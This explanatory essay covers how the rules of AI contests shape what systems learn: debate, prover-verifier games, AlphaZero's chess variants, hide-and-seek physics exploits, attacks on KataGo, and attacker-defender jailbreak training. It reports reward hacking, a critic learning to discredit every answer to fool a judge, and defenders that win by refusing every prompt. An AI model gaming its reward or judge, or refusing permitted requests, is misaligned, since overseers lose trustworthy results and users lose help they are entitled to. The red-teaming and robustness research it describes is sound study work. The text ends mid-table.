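# Designing the rules of contests between AI systems: self-play, adversarial training and debate

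## What the rules of an AI contest consist of

In a contest between AI systems, developers reward the systems for beating each other. For example, two copies of a program might play Go, one model might write prompts meant to get a forbidden answer out of another, or two models might argue about a question in front of a judge. The rules of a contest are everything its designer fixes beforehand, from the order of turns to the score each side receives at the end. Training then shapes the players to win under those rules, whether or not that leads to what the designer intended.

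Developers turn to contests largely because good supervision is scarce. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) points out that most practical work, such as answering emails or running a business, doesn't come with a score as board games do, so a person or another model has to supply one. That supervisor can overlook a flaw, and the risk grows as the systems under supervision become more capable than the supervisor. Researchers call methods by which a weaker supervisor can correctly reward a stronger AI system scalable oversight. A contest is one such method, in which the designer rewards a second AI system for finding and pointing out the fault. This may reveal errors that the supervisor would have missed alone. As in board games, the opponent also improves along with the player, so the task keeps getting harder at about the right pace. *AI safety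 via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) cites this benefit in favour of its proposal to train models by having them argue.

### The aim, the rules and the behaviour

The rules of a contest are distinct from the developer's aim and from how the trained system ends up behaving. The aim is what the developer wants, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems. The rules stand in for the aim, because a training program can act only on quantities it can compute. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) calls the aim the "ideal specification" and what the designer actually implements the "design specification", which includes the environment and the training algorithm as well as the reward.

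The rules usually shape behaviour through reinforcement learning. The system acts and receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, a training algorithm adjusts the system's parameters so that actions which brought a high reward become more likely. The algorithm uses only the reward, not the aim. If a model receives 1 whenever a judge accepts its answer and 0 otherwise, training will make accepted answers more frequent. Correct answers will become more frequent only to the extent that the judge accepts correct answers and rejects incorrect ones.

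Reward hacking occurs when the measured reward rises while the intended performance stalls or falls. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe the wider pattern as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, and compare it to a student copying a classmate's homework. Leike and colleagues reproduce a clear case from Atari games, in which experimenters trained a reward model, a network that predicts how a human would rate the play, then froze it and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its true game score collapsed. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found the same pattern in a language model trained without an opponent to satisfy an AI judge on mathematics problems. Its reward kept rising after its accuracy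 had begun to fall.

Correct rules can also lead an agent to learn the wrong behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which an agent earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot always visited them in that order, so the agent could earn reward by following it, and it learned to do so. When the experimenters swapped in a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent kept following and accumulated negative reward, although it could observe that reward and the rules had never rewarded a wrong visit. A player that has met only one kind of opponent can make a similar mistake, which is one reason the choice of opponents belongs among the rules.

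### The parts of a rulebook

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed a contest to counter the reward hacking just described. It is a convenient example because it is recent and its parts are all explicit. One player, the proposer, writes a solution to a mathematics problem. The other, the critic, attacks the solution. A judge decides whether the proposer wins.

| Part | What the designer decides | What Kenton and colleagues chose |
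|---|---|---|
| Roles | Who offers an answer, who attacks it, who may pick a side | One proposer and one critic, told apart by their prompts |
| Moves | What a player may submit, and how much of it | A written solution with a final answer; critiques of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run |
| Hidden information | What each side and the judge can see | Private reasoning that neither the opponent nor the judge sees; no access to the correct answer for anyone |
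| Turn order | Who speaks when, and who has the last word | Proposer, then critic; a longer version adds a rebuttal by the proposer |
| Ending | When play stops | After a fixed number of turns |
| Judge | Whose verdict counts, and on what question | A smaller model, frozen during training, which rules on the final answer and not on the reasoning |
| Payoffs | What each side receives | The proposer gets its share of eight sampled verdicts, the critic gets the rest; both lose reward for breaking format or length rules |
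| Opponents | Whom each player trains against | The same model in the other role |

The last row describes self-play, which means training a system against current or past copies of itself. Here one model plays both roles with a single set of parameters. Roughly half of each training batch improves it as proposer and half improves it as critic. This guarantees an opponent of comparable general ability at every stage without the designer having to find or build one.

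Payoffs determine how far the players' interests conflict. In a zero-sum contest the payoffs add up to zero, so one side gains what the other loses. In a constant-sum contest they add up to some other fixed number. Kenton and colleagues use the constant-sum form. If six of eight verdicts favour the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Subtracting one half from every payoff would make the total zero without changing how either player ranks its own options. (The penalties are a small exception, because a critic that exceeds its word limit loses reward that nobody else collects.) The important feature of both forms is that the players have no joint gain to win by cooperating against the judge. They may be able to gain this way when payoffs have no fixed total, a structure game theorists call general-sum. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a textbook-length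 comparison of game theory and reinforcement learning, calls the choice among these structures "the single most consequential line in an environment specification".

### Working out which strategies the rules favour

A designer would like to know what AI systems will learn from a set of rules before paying for the training run. Game theory has several definitions of a solution, and three of them recur in work on AI contests.

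A dominant strategy is best for a player whatever the opponent does. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each receives 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the other player receives 0. Defecting scores higher against either choice, so a player can choose it without predicting what the opponent will do. Dominant strategies therefore give a designer the safest predictions of how players will behave, which is useful when the dominant strategy is the one the designer wanted.

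Most contests have no dominant strategy, and the usual prediction is then a Nash equilibrium: a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own strategy alone. An equilibrium is stable but may be a poor outcome by every other standard. The only Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, which yields 2 points in total, while cooperation would have yielded 6. Training does not always reach an equilibrium either. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose at random with equal odds. A learner that always plays whichever move currently looks best cannot represent that strategy, and Garrido-Merchán notes that two such learners will keep cycling through the moves for as long as the run lasts.

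A Stackelberg equilibrium describes contests in which one side commits first. The leader fixes its strategy, anticipating that the follower will observe it and reply as well as it can. In a training run, this means that one side's parameters stay fixed while the other side trains to convergence. Committing first gives the leader no advantage in zero-sum contests, but it can help considerably in others. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, the leader has two actions, and the first earns it 1 point more than the second whatever the follower does. The follower earns a point for matching the leader's action and nothing otherwise. If both move at once, the leader takes its better action, the follower matches it, and the leader gets 2 points. If the leader instead commits publicly to choosing by a fair coin toss, the follower does equally well with either action, and when it breaks the tie in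 the leader's favour, the leader averages 3.5 points.

The relation between a developer and a model in training has the same structure. The developer commits to a reward, and training moves the model's parameters toward the best response to it. On Garrido-Merchán's reading, reward hacking resembles a contractor taking advantage of a badly written contract more than a malfunction, and the remedy is to fix the reward.

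Whether a contest works can depend on which player commits to a strategy first. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a game in which the judge also learns. A powerful prover network tries to get a "yes" on every problem, and the judge, a weaker verifier network, tries to answer correctly. The designer hopes for a reliable method of proof, one that always lets a prover establish a true "yes" and never lets any prover establish a false one. The paper compares eight versions of the game that differ only in who commits first and when the players learn the problem. A reliable method of proof is an equilibrium in three of them.

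Every equilibrium is a reliable method of proof only when the verifier commits first, before the problem appears. If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to any pattern in the prover's messages, so the prover does best by sending messages that carry no information. If the verifier knows the problem before it settles its strategy, it can output the right answer and ignore the prover, and no method of proof develops. If both commit at once, before seeing the problem, the reliable method is an equilibrium, but so is a state in which the verifier ignores everything the prover sends.

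Later designs also have one player commit to a strategy first, but they differ on which player. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) again has the verifier commit first. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes a contest between two debaters in which the proposer must commit first, because the paper's method for constructing the opponent's strategy works only once the proposer's strategy is fixed.

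### An invented example

A small calculation with made-up numbers shows how much can depend on the critic. A model can solve half of the problems it receives. A judge accepts 90% of its correct answers, 30% of its plain wrong answers and 70% of its bluffs, which are wrong answers written to look convincing. The model's payoff is its acceptance rate. For now, suppose the model can either attempt every problem honestly and submit the result plainly, or skip the work and bluff every time.

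Without a critic, honest effort earns 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60 while bluffing earns 0.70, so training pushes the model toward bluffing.

With a critic that finds real faults, the judge accepts 80% of correct answers (the criticism leads it to reject some good ones), 20% of ordinary wrong answers and 30% of bluffs. Honest effort earns 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.50, and bluffing earns 0.30. Both figures are lower than before, but honest effort now earns more than bluffing, and only the comparison between strategies affects the direction of training.

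A different critic might learn to persuade the judge to reject 80% of all proposals, right or wrong. Both of the proposer's strategies then earn 0.20, so the proposer has no reason to be right. The table below shows the full set of constant-sum payoffs, with the proposer's first in each cell.

| | Proposer makes an honest attempt | Proposer bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Critic stays silent | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.70, 0.30 |
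| Critic finds real faults | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.30, 0.70 |
| Critic discredits everything | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.20, 0.80 |

If the critic can only stay silent or find real faults, its dominant strategy is to find faults. The proposer's best reply is honest effort, and this pair of strategies is the only Nash equilibrium. Honest effort is not a dominant strategy for the proposer, though, because bluffing would work better against a silent critic. The good outcome therefore depends on the critic being skilled at finding faults and continuing to look for them.

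A model that can tell which problems it has failed to solve can also submit its correct answers and bluff on the rest. This scores 0.80 without a critic and 0.55 with the fault-finding critic, which is still more than the 0.50 for plain honesty. The fault-finding critic raises the advantage of a correct answer over a bluff from 0.20 to 0.50 per problem, giving the model a strong incentive to solve the problems it can. But leaving a failed answer undisguised would score higher than bluffing only if the judge accepted bluffs less often than plain mistakes.

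The bottom row is the most troublesome. Discrediting everything gives the critic 0.80 in both columns, more than any alternative, so it is the critic's dominant strategy once it becomes possible. Any choice by the proposer is then consistent with equilibrium. This is judge hacking, a form of reward hacking that exploits the judge's errors. Kenton and colleagues saw a version of it in early runs without a word limit, when the critic came to win almost every problem. A designer who wants the middle row needs rules that make discrediting everything impossible or unrewarding but still let the critic explain a real fault.

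## Self-play in games whose rules are complete

In the invented example, the critic could win by discrediting every answer because a fallible judge decided the payoffs. Chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) need no judge because a short program can list the legal moves in any position and determine who has won. A player can raise its payoff only by winning, which is also what the designer wants. Self-play had its early successes in games like these, including backgammon in the 1990s, and they are still the easiest place to see how each part of the rules affects the players.

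### How AlphaZero learned from rules and results

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go without human games to imitate. Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it only the rules and trained a separate copy for each game (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move, which serves as a first guess at what is worth examining. It also returns a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the final result. The network's parameters start out random, so at first both outputs are useless. They improve through a loop:

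1. Before each move, the search simulates many continuations from the current position. It favours moves that the network rates as likely, moves that have led to good estimates so far, and moves it has rarely tried.
2. The program plays a move, usually one that the search visited often. The same network then plays the other side in the same way, until the game ends.
3. The rules score the final position as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss.
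4. For each position in the game, the training algorithm moves the network's estimate toward the actual result. It also moves the network's probabilities toward the proportions in which the search divided its visits among the moves.
5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

In symbols, step 4 reduces (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a), plus a small penalty on large parameters, where z is the game's result and v is the network's estimate of it. For each move a, π(a) is the share of the search that went to that move, and p(a) is the probability the network gave it.

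The loop works because looking ahead usually produces a better move than a first guess. The network learns to guess immediately what the search took many simulations to find, so the next search starts from better guesses. The network also trains on the game's result z, because otherwise it would learn only to match its own search, whether or not the search was any good.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the reigning computer chess champion, after four hours of training, but it used 5,000 specialised processors to generate games in parallel. In a 100-game match at one minute per move, the fully trained program won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. It also beat Elmo, the leading shogi program, by 90 games to 8 with 2 draws. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions per second and AlphaZero only 80,000, which suggests that AlphaZero's network had become very good at choosing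 which moves to examine.

### Changing the rules of chess

Since AlphaZero needs only the rules of a game, a designer can change one, retrain the program and see how play changes. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) did this for nine variants of chess in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, working with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. They trained a network from scratch for each variant. Each program then played itself 10,000 times at one second per move and 1,000 times at one minute per move. To avoid repeating nearly the same game, the program chose each side's first ten moves with some randomness.

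*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* also estimated each piece's value by fitting a simple model that predicts a game's result from the differences between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, then dividing each piece's weight by the pawn's. The table combines these estimates with draw rates calculated from the paper's game counts.

| Variant | Rule change | Draws, 1 second | Draws, 1 minute | Knight, in pawns | Queen, in pawns |
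|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | None | 88.2% | 97.9% | 3.05 | 9.50 |
| No-castling | No castling at any point | 84.4% | 96.8% | 2.97 | 9.49 |
| No-castling (10) | No castling in the first ten moves | 90.0% | 98.5% | 3.14 | 9.85 |
| Pawn one square | Pawns never move two squares | 88.9% | 98.8% | 2.95 | 9.62 |
| Stalemate=win | Forcing stalemate wins instead of drawing | 86.1% | 97.1% | 2.95 | 8.96 |
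| Torpedo | Pawns may move two squares from anywhere | 71.9% | 89.4% | 2.25 | 7.12 |
| Semi-torpedo | Pawns may move two squares from their second or third rank | 81.0% | 96.4% | 2.72 | 8.30 |
| Pawn-back | Pawns may also step backward | 91.6% | 99.0% | 2.65 | 9.39 |
| Pawn-sideways | Pawns may also step sideways | 88.2% | 98.0% | 1.80 | 5.92 |
| Self-capture | Players may capture their own pieces | 87.8% | 98.1% | 3.10 | 9.42 |

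Torpedo chess had the largest effect on results. Pawns become queens when they reach the far side of the board, and they get there much faster in Torpedo, so they are worth more relative to the other pieces. White benefits most, because moving first matters more in a faster game. At one minute per move, White scored 54.0% in Torpedo (counting a draw as half a win) and 50.8% in classical chess. Pawn-sideways hardly changed the draw rate but altered the play more than any other rule. The program often gave up a knight or bishop for two pawns, which is usually a bad trade in classical chess, and Kramnik found some of the resulting patterns "alien".

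The two castling variants show how hard it can be to predict the effect of a rule from its description. Castling moves the king to safety and brings a rook into play. When castling is banned entirely, both kings stay exposed, so both sides attack at once and draws become less common. Banning it for only the first ten moves made draws more common, because castling is so valuable that AlphaZero steered toward slow, closed positions and castled once the ban ended.

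Other rule changes also had surprising effects. Pawn-back produced the most draws, yet Kramnik observed that it permits bolder play, because a player can push a pawn early and bring it back later to cover the squares it left. Pawn one square removes legal moves, but the study estimated that it has about 8 × 10¹⁶ plausible openings of 20 moves, compared with 2.6 × 10¹² in classical chess. Counting stalemate as a win reduced draws only slightly in these games, though chess players have long debated whether it would make top-level play much more decisive. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero*, a later article on the same experiments, reports 2.4% fewer draws than in classical chess at one second per move and 0.8% fewer at one minute.

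Some odd behaviour came from what the payoff left out. In about 1% of self-captures, AlphaZero took its own queen, mostly in positions it was already winning. In the Stalemate=win variant, 37% of decisive games at one second per move ended in stalemate, partly because the program often chose stalemate when checkmate was also available. Every win was worth +1, so training did not reward finishing quickly or neatly. A designer who cares about speed or neatness has to include it in the payoff.

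These results describe how AlphaZero plays, and other players may respond differently to the same rules. Draws became more common in every variant when the program had more time, so the one-second results partly measure how difficult each variant is to calculate. Human players, who calculate far less, may find the differences between variants larger. In the first no-castling tournament, a fast-play event in Chennai in January 2020, 89% of games had a winner, compared with about 3% of AlphaZero's no-castling games at one minute per move.

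### When a simulator supplies the rules

The designer of a chess program knows every rule in it, but a physics simulator has far more rules, many of them side effects of how its programmers modeled contact and force. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each moment, the hiders received +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. During the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

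After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them in place, although the payoffs did not directly reward using boxes or ramps. About 75 million games later, the seekers were using ramps to get over the walls. Within another 10 million games, the hiders responded by moving the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there. The researchers expected play to settle then.

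In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, the seekers had learned to "box surf" by 380 million games. They brought a box to a locked ramp, used the ramp to climb onto the box, and rode it to the hiders' shelter. The simulator let agents apply a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground, so an agent that grabbed the box beneath it could move the box and itself together. The hiders then learned to lock the boxes before building. OpenAI wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of these strategies.

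Other exploits appeared during development. According to Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's list, some hiders abused the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and some seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. In rare cases, hiders picked up a box and ran away with it endlessly. To keep agents from leaving, Baker and colleagues subtracted 10 points from any that strayed too far outside the play area.

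Competition sometimes closes a loophole without the designer's help. Box surfing hurt the hiders, who could counter it by locking the boxes, although teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all. A seeker is less able to counter a hider who runs away forever, so the designer had to change the payoff. An exploit that helps both sides, or that neither side can punish, will also survive training unless someone notices it and changes the rules.

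### Why the latest opponent is not enough

The hide-and-seek agents and AlphaZero trained mainly against current copies of themselves, which can send training in circles.

Rock-paper-scissors, like matching pennies, has no single best move, so it shows the problem clearly. If each new version of a player learns the best reply to the version before it, and the first always plays rock, then the second always plays paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Each version beats its predecessor every time, so a chart of those results would suggest steady progress, even though the fourth version is identical to the first.

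The cycle slows down if each version instead learns the best reply to the average of all earlier versions. If a new version copies its predecessor's move when two replies are equally good, one version plays rock, the next three play paper, the next six play scissors, the next nine play rock, the next twelve play paper, and so on. Each stretch is longer than the last because a growing history takes longer to outweigh. The shares of the three moves across all versions approach one third each, which is the game's only equilibrium.

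| Versions so far | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average payoff of the best reply to this mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 0.30 |
| 85 | 33% | 42% | 25% | 0.09 |
| 14,851 | 34.0% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 0.007 |

The last column shows how much an opponent who knows the mixture could win per game. It falls toward zero, so the mixture becomes almost impossible to exploit, but the individual versions do not improve. Version 14,851 always plays rock and loses to paper. To benefit from the averaging, a designer has to keep the old versions and choose among them at random, or train a single player to imitate the mixture.

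DeepMind faced this kind of cycling in StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build armies while seeing only part of the map. An early attack can beat an opponent who is investing in the economy, a solid defence can beat the early attack, and investment can beat an opponent who spends too much on defence. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues described the solution in *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They trained their program, AlphaStar, in a league of many agents and regularly added frozen copies of the current agents to the league.

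The league's agents differed mainly in whom they played. The main agents, which the developers wanted to make strong, played against themselves and the league's past members, and more often against opponents they struggled to beat. Main exploiters played against the main agents. They needed only one reliable way to win to expose a weakness, so they did not have to be good at StarCraft in general. The developers trained league exploiters to find strategies that worked against the league as a whole. They periodically reset both kinds of exploiter to an earlier starting point so that further training would find new weaknesses. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster rank with all three of the game's playable races, placing it above 99.8% of ranked human players.

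Keeping old opponents in the pool stops an agent from forgetting how to beat them, much as averaging does in rock-paper-scissors. The exploiters also search for strategies that have not yet appeared, which averaging cannot do. Rock-paper-scissors has only three moves, so a few versions of the agent are enough to cover every kind of opponent. In a large game, most possible opponents will never appear unless training includes a search for them.

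### Adversaries that beat superhuman Go programs

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested whether such problems persist in KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned through self-play much as AlphaZero did. Many researchers had expected the strongest board-game programs to be free of these problems, because they thought that as players of a game like Go improve, cycles become rare and a player who beats strong opponents also beats weak ones.

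Researchers froze KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat it. The adversary could make only legal moves, and it could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the network's parameters. When the adversary searched ahead, it used that network to predict KataGo's replies, instead of assuming that KataGo would play as the adversary would. A new adversary loses nearly every game to a strong opponent and learns little from losing, so they started it against early versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as its win rate rose. In game theory terms, KataGo had committed to a strategy and the adversary was learning the best response to it.

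#### A win through the scoring rule

The earliest successful adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, although training it took only 0.13% as much computing power as training KataGo. It won on a technicality in the scoring. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and the game ends when both pass. Human players then usually agree on which stones would inevitably be captured and remove them before counting. Computer Go often uses the Tromp-Taylor rules, which skip this step so that a program can score any final position automatically.

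The adversary secured a small corner and scattered stones through the much larger area KataGo controlled. A human player would have dismissed those stones as lost. KataGo passed without capturing them, the adversary passed as well, and the game ended. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, KataGo received no points for territory that still contained enemy stones, so the adversary won.

KataGo's developers had trained and configured it for these scoring rules, so the wins were legitimate under the rules, but they were little evidence of its skill at Go as people play it. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. The ban made little difference to KataGo's strength.

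#### A win on the board

Wang and colleagues then trained another adversary against the patched program, and this one exploited a weakness in KataGo's play. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

KataGo lost less often to the adversary when it searched more, but it still lost most games. At 4,096 visits, a measure of how much the program searches before each move, KataGo is far stronger than the best human players. The adversary won 97.3% of games against the unpatched program at that setting. It still won 72% of a 50-game sample at ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

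The adversary beats KataGo but is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo. Because of the argument about strong players, people had thought such a rock-paper-scissors cycle unlikely at a superhuman level of play. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the technique by studying the adversary's games. Without computer assistance, he won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. The weakness was not specific to KataGo, and other people have since used the method against several other leading programs.

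KataGo had been in public use since 2019, but neither human play nor the huge number of games in its training seems to have exposed this weakness before a dedicated opponent with a fraction of the resources found it.

#### Attempts at defence

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training games, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others by training new adversaries against each.

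| Defence | New adversary's method | Defender's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on hand-made ring positions, version of December 2023 | Inducing KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Same defence with more positions, version of May 2024 | A larger, longer ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
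| Same nine rounds | A different ring, found by a newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Same nine rounds | Same newly trained approach | 4,096 | 4% |
| A different kind of neural network | A ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine-round defence is the closest of these to the averaging procedure. In each round, the researchers trained an adversary against the current defender, then trained the defender to resist it, using data that included games from every earlier round. With modest search, the final defender beat all the adversaries that the earlier defenders had trained against. It remained vulnerable to new ones, even though nearly all of them used some form of the same ring attack. The variations look minor to human players, who can handle any of them once they know the idea. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning the general concept.

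The defence still had some value. The newly trained adversary in the table won 81% of its games against a defender using 512 visits but only 4% against one using 4,096, whereas the original adversary had easily beaten the undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, so a more efficient way to generate varied attackers might lead to a much better defence.

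Tseng and colleagues tested one explanation for the weakness by using a different neural network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails on large rings. The researchers trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and the same attack beat it too.

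This leaves self-play as a leading possible cause. A program that plays only opponents with its own strength and habits may learn a flawed way of judging positions, because no opponent exploits the flaw. The researchers reached this explanation by eliminating others, though, and they do not rule out that a much larger transformer or some other network would avoid the problem. Both teams suggest that training against a varied population of opponents, as AlphaStar did, might work better than ordinary self-play, but neither trained a Go program that way.

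KataGo trained under rules that rewarded the right thing, but it still failed when it met an unfamiliar kind of player. The same happened to the agent that learned to follow an expert bot between coloured spheres.

### From language games to reasoning tests

More recent work uses self-play to make language models better at tasks other than the game itself. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on three games with exact rules: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker with a three-card deck) and a simple negotiation game. The model reads a description of the current position, writes out its reasoning and states a move. A program checks the move and updates the game. The games are zero-sum, and the model receives a payoff of +1, 0 or −1 only at the end.

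As in Kenton and colleagues' contest, a single model plays both sides. This caused a difficulty because the two sides often have unequal chances. If moving first in tic-tac-toe usually leads to a win, winning from that side is weak evidence that the model played well. The researchers keep a running average of the results for each side of each game and train on the difference between the actual result and that average. If the first player averages 0.4 and the second −0.4, a win counts as 0.6 for the first player but 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps.

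The researchers then gave the models eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge that were not part of the training. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model not yet trained to follow instructions, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%. The average for the larger Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 39.5% to 49.6%. The gains varied widely between tests. The 4B model improved from 42.4% to 61.6% on problems from a 2023 American mathematics competition, but only from 73.4% to 78.2% on MATH500, a broader set of mathematics problems.

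Training the 4B model to imitate 25,000 games by a stronger model raised its average to only 39.7%, so self-play helped more than imitation did. Self-play on Kuhn poker alone raised the average to 43.4%, so the other two games added only about one percentage point. Fixed opponents worked less well than self-play, because a model can learn to exploit one opponent's habits and then has nothing more to learn from it. The researchers also found that the models' written reasoning used some of the same methods in the games and in the mathematics, such as working through cases one by one and calculating expected values.

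The benefit depended heavily on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, gained only 2.0 percentage points. Part of the improvement in the Qwen models may therefore come from learning to reason at length before answering, which other kinds of training can also teach. This is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, because the games also helped a model that had already trained extensively on reasoning problems.

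Such transfer is not automatic. Baker and colleagues tested their hide-and-seek agents on five related tasks, such as remembering a location or building a shelter around an object. The agents did slightly better than untrained ones on three of them. On the shelter task they learned a little more slowly than agents starting from scratch, although they had built shelters over hundreds of millions of games. In both experiments, players were rewarded only for winning the game, so researchers needed separate tests to find out whether the players had learned anything useful beyond it.

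## Setting payoffs for attackers and defenders in safety training

Researchers found KataGo's weakness only when they trained an opponent solely to beat it. Developers of language models also train attackers to find weaknesses. They teach chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but some users look for jailbreaks, which are wordings that get around that training. If an attacker model finds these wordings first, a defender model can learn to resist them. What the two models learn depends on their payoffs. The most obvious payoff is a penalty for each harmful answer, but under that rule the defender's best strategy is to refuse everything.

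### Training against the worst case

The standard formula for adversarial training comes from work on image classifiers. Changes to a photograph that are too small for a person to notice can make a classifier name the wrong object. To prevent this, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed choosing the network's parameters to solve a min-max problem:

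min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label and θ stands for the network's parameters. The loss, L, grows as the network's answer gets worse. The attacker adds a change δ to the image, chosen from S, the set of changes the rules permit. E is the average over all images. The attacker finds the permitted change to each image that causes the greatest loss, and the defender adjusts the network's parameters to minimize the average of those worst losses.

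Training alternates between the two steps. An attack program repeatedly nudges the pixels in whatever direction raises the loss, and then the training algorithm updates the network on the altered images. Under the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried, their best network for handwritten digits still classified more than 89% of images correctly, and their network for small colour photographs classified 46% correctly. If training could bring the worst-case loss close to zero, no change in S would fool the network, though changes outside S still might.

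S is much harder to define for a language model, because a jailbreak can look nothing like the plain request behind it. Designers therefore have a second language model search for damaging prompts, and use a judge to discard attempts that change the original request's meaning.

### One model in both roles

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a single model as both attacker and defender, a method they call Self-RedTeam. The attacker rewrites a simple request to mislead a chatbot, and the defender answers the rewritten prompt. Both reason in private before writing. A classifier then labels whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal.

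In the theoretical version of this game, the defender tries to raise a payoff between −1 and 1 and the attacker tries to lower it. A harmful answer scores −1 and a safe answer scores 0 or more. Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely. If it answered some prompt harmfully, the attacker could send that prompt every time and keep the defender's payoff at −1. The defender would then gain by refusing every prompt instead, which scores at least 0, so the original strategies would not be an equilibrium.

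The theorem does not show that training will reach an equilibrium, as its authors acknowledge. *MAGIC* (2026), which analyses a version of the game with sequential moves, adds that when the defender's answers vary, the guarantee covers only the average payoff. For example, a defender that answers a prompt harmfully one time in four, earning −1, and earns 1 the other three times averages 0.5, which would satisfy the condition.

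The proof also says nothing about whether the defender is useful. It works because refusing everything is always available and always safe.

### Why refusing everything can win

Suppose a model receives 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful. The designer deducts 1 point for each harmful answer. The table compares three hypothetical models as the designer raises the penalty for refusing a harmless prompt.

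| Model | Refusal is free | Refusal costs 0.02 | Refusal costs 0.2 | Refusal costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | −18 | −180 | −1,800 |
| Answers 20 harmful prompts, refuses 45 harmless ones | −20 | −20.9 | −29 | −110 |
| Answers everything | −100 | −100 | −100 | −100 |

With no penalty for refusal, a model that refuses everything scores 0, the best possible result. With a penalty of 0.2, it scores −180 and the more selective model scores −29. The selective model scores higher than the one that refuses everything once the penalty exceeds about 0.023. Above about 1.78, answering everything scores best of the three strategies, so the designer can also set the penalty too high.

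These thresholds depend on the mix of prompts. If every training prompt is harmful, no refusal is needless, so the penalty for needless refusals never applies, however large the designer makes it. An attacker that earns points only for eliciting harmful answers has no incentive to write harmless prompts, so the designer has to supply them and give the attacker an incentive to use them.

Liu and colleagues did both. Half of their 26,000 starting prompts were harmless, and the attacker rewrote some of these to look dangerous. In the payoffs below, h is the weight on harmful answers and f is the weight on refusing correctly.

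| Prompt | Defender's response | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | h + f | −h − f |
| Harmful | Answers harmfully | −h − f | h + f |
| Harmful | Answers harmlessly without refusing | h − f | −h + f |
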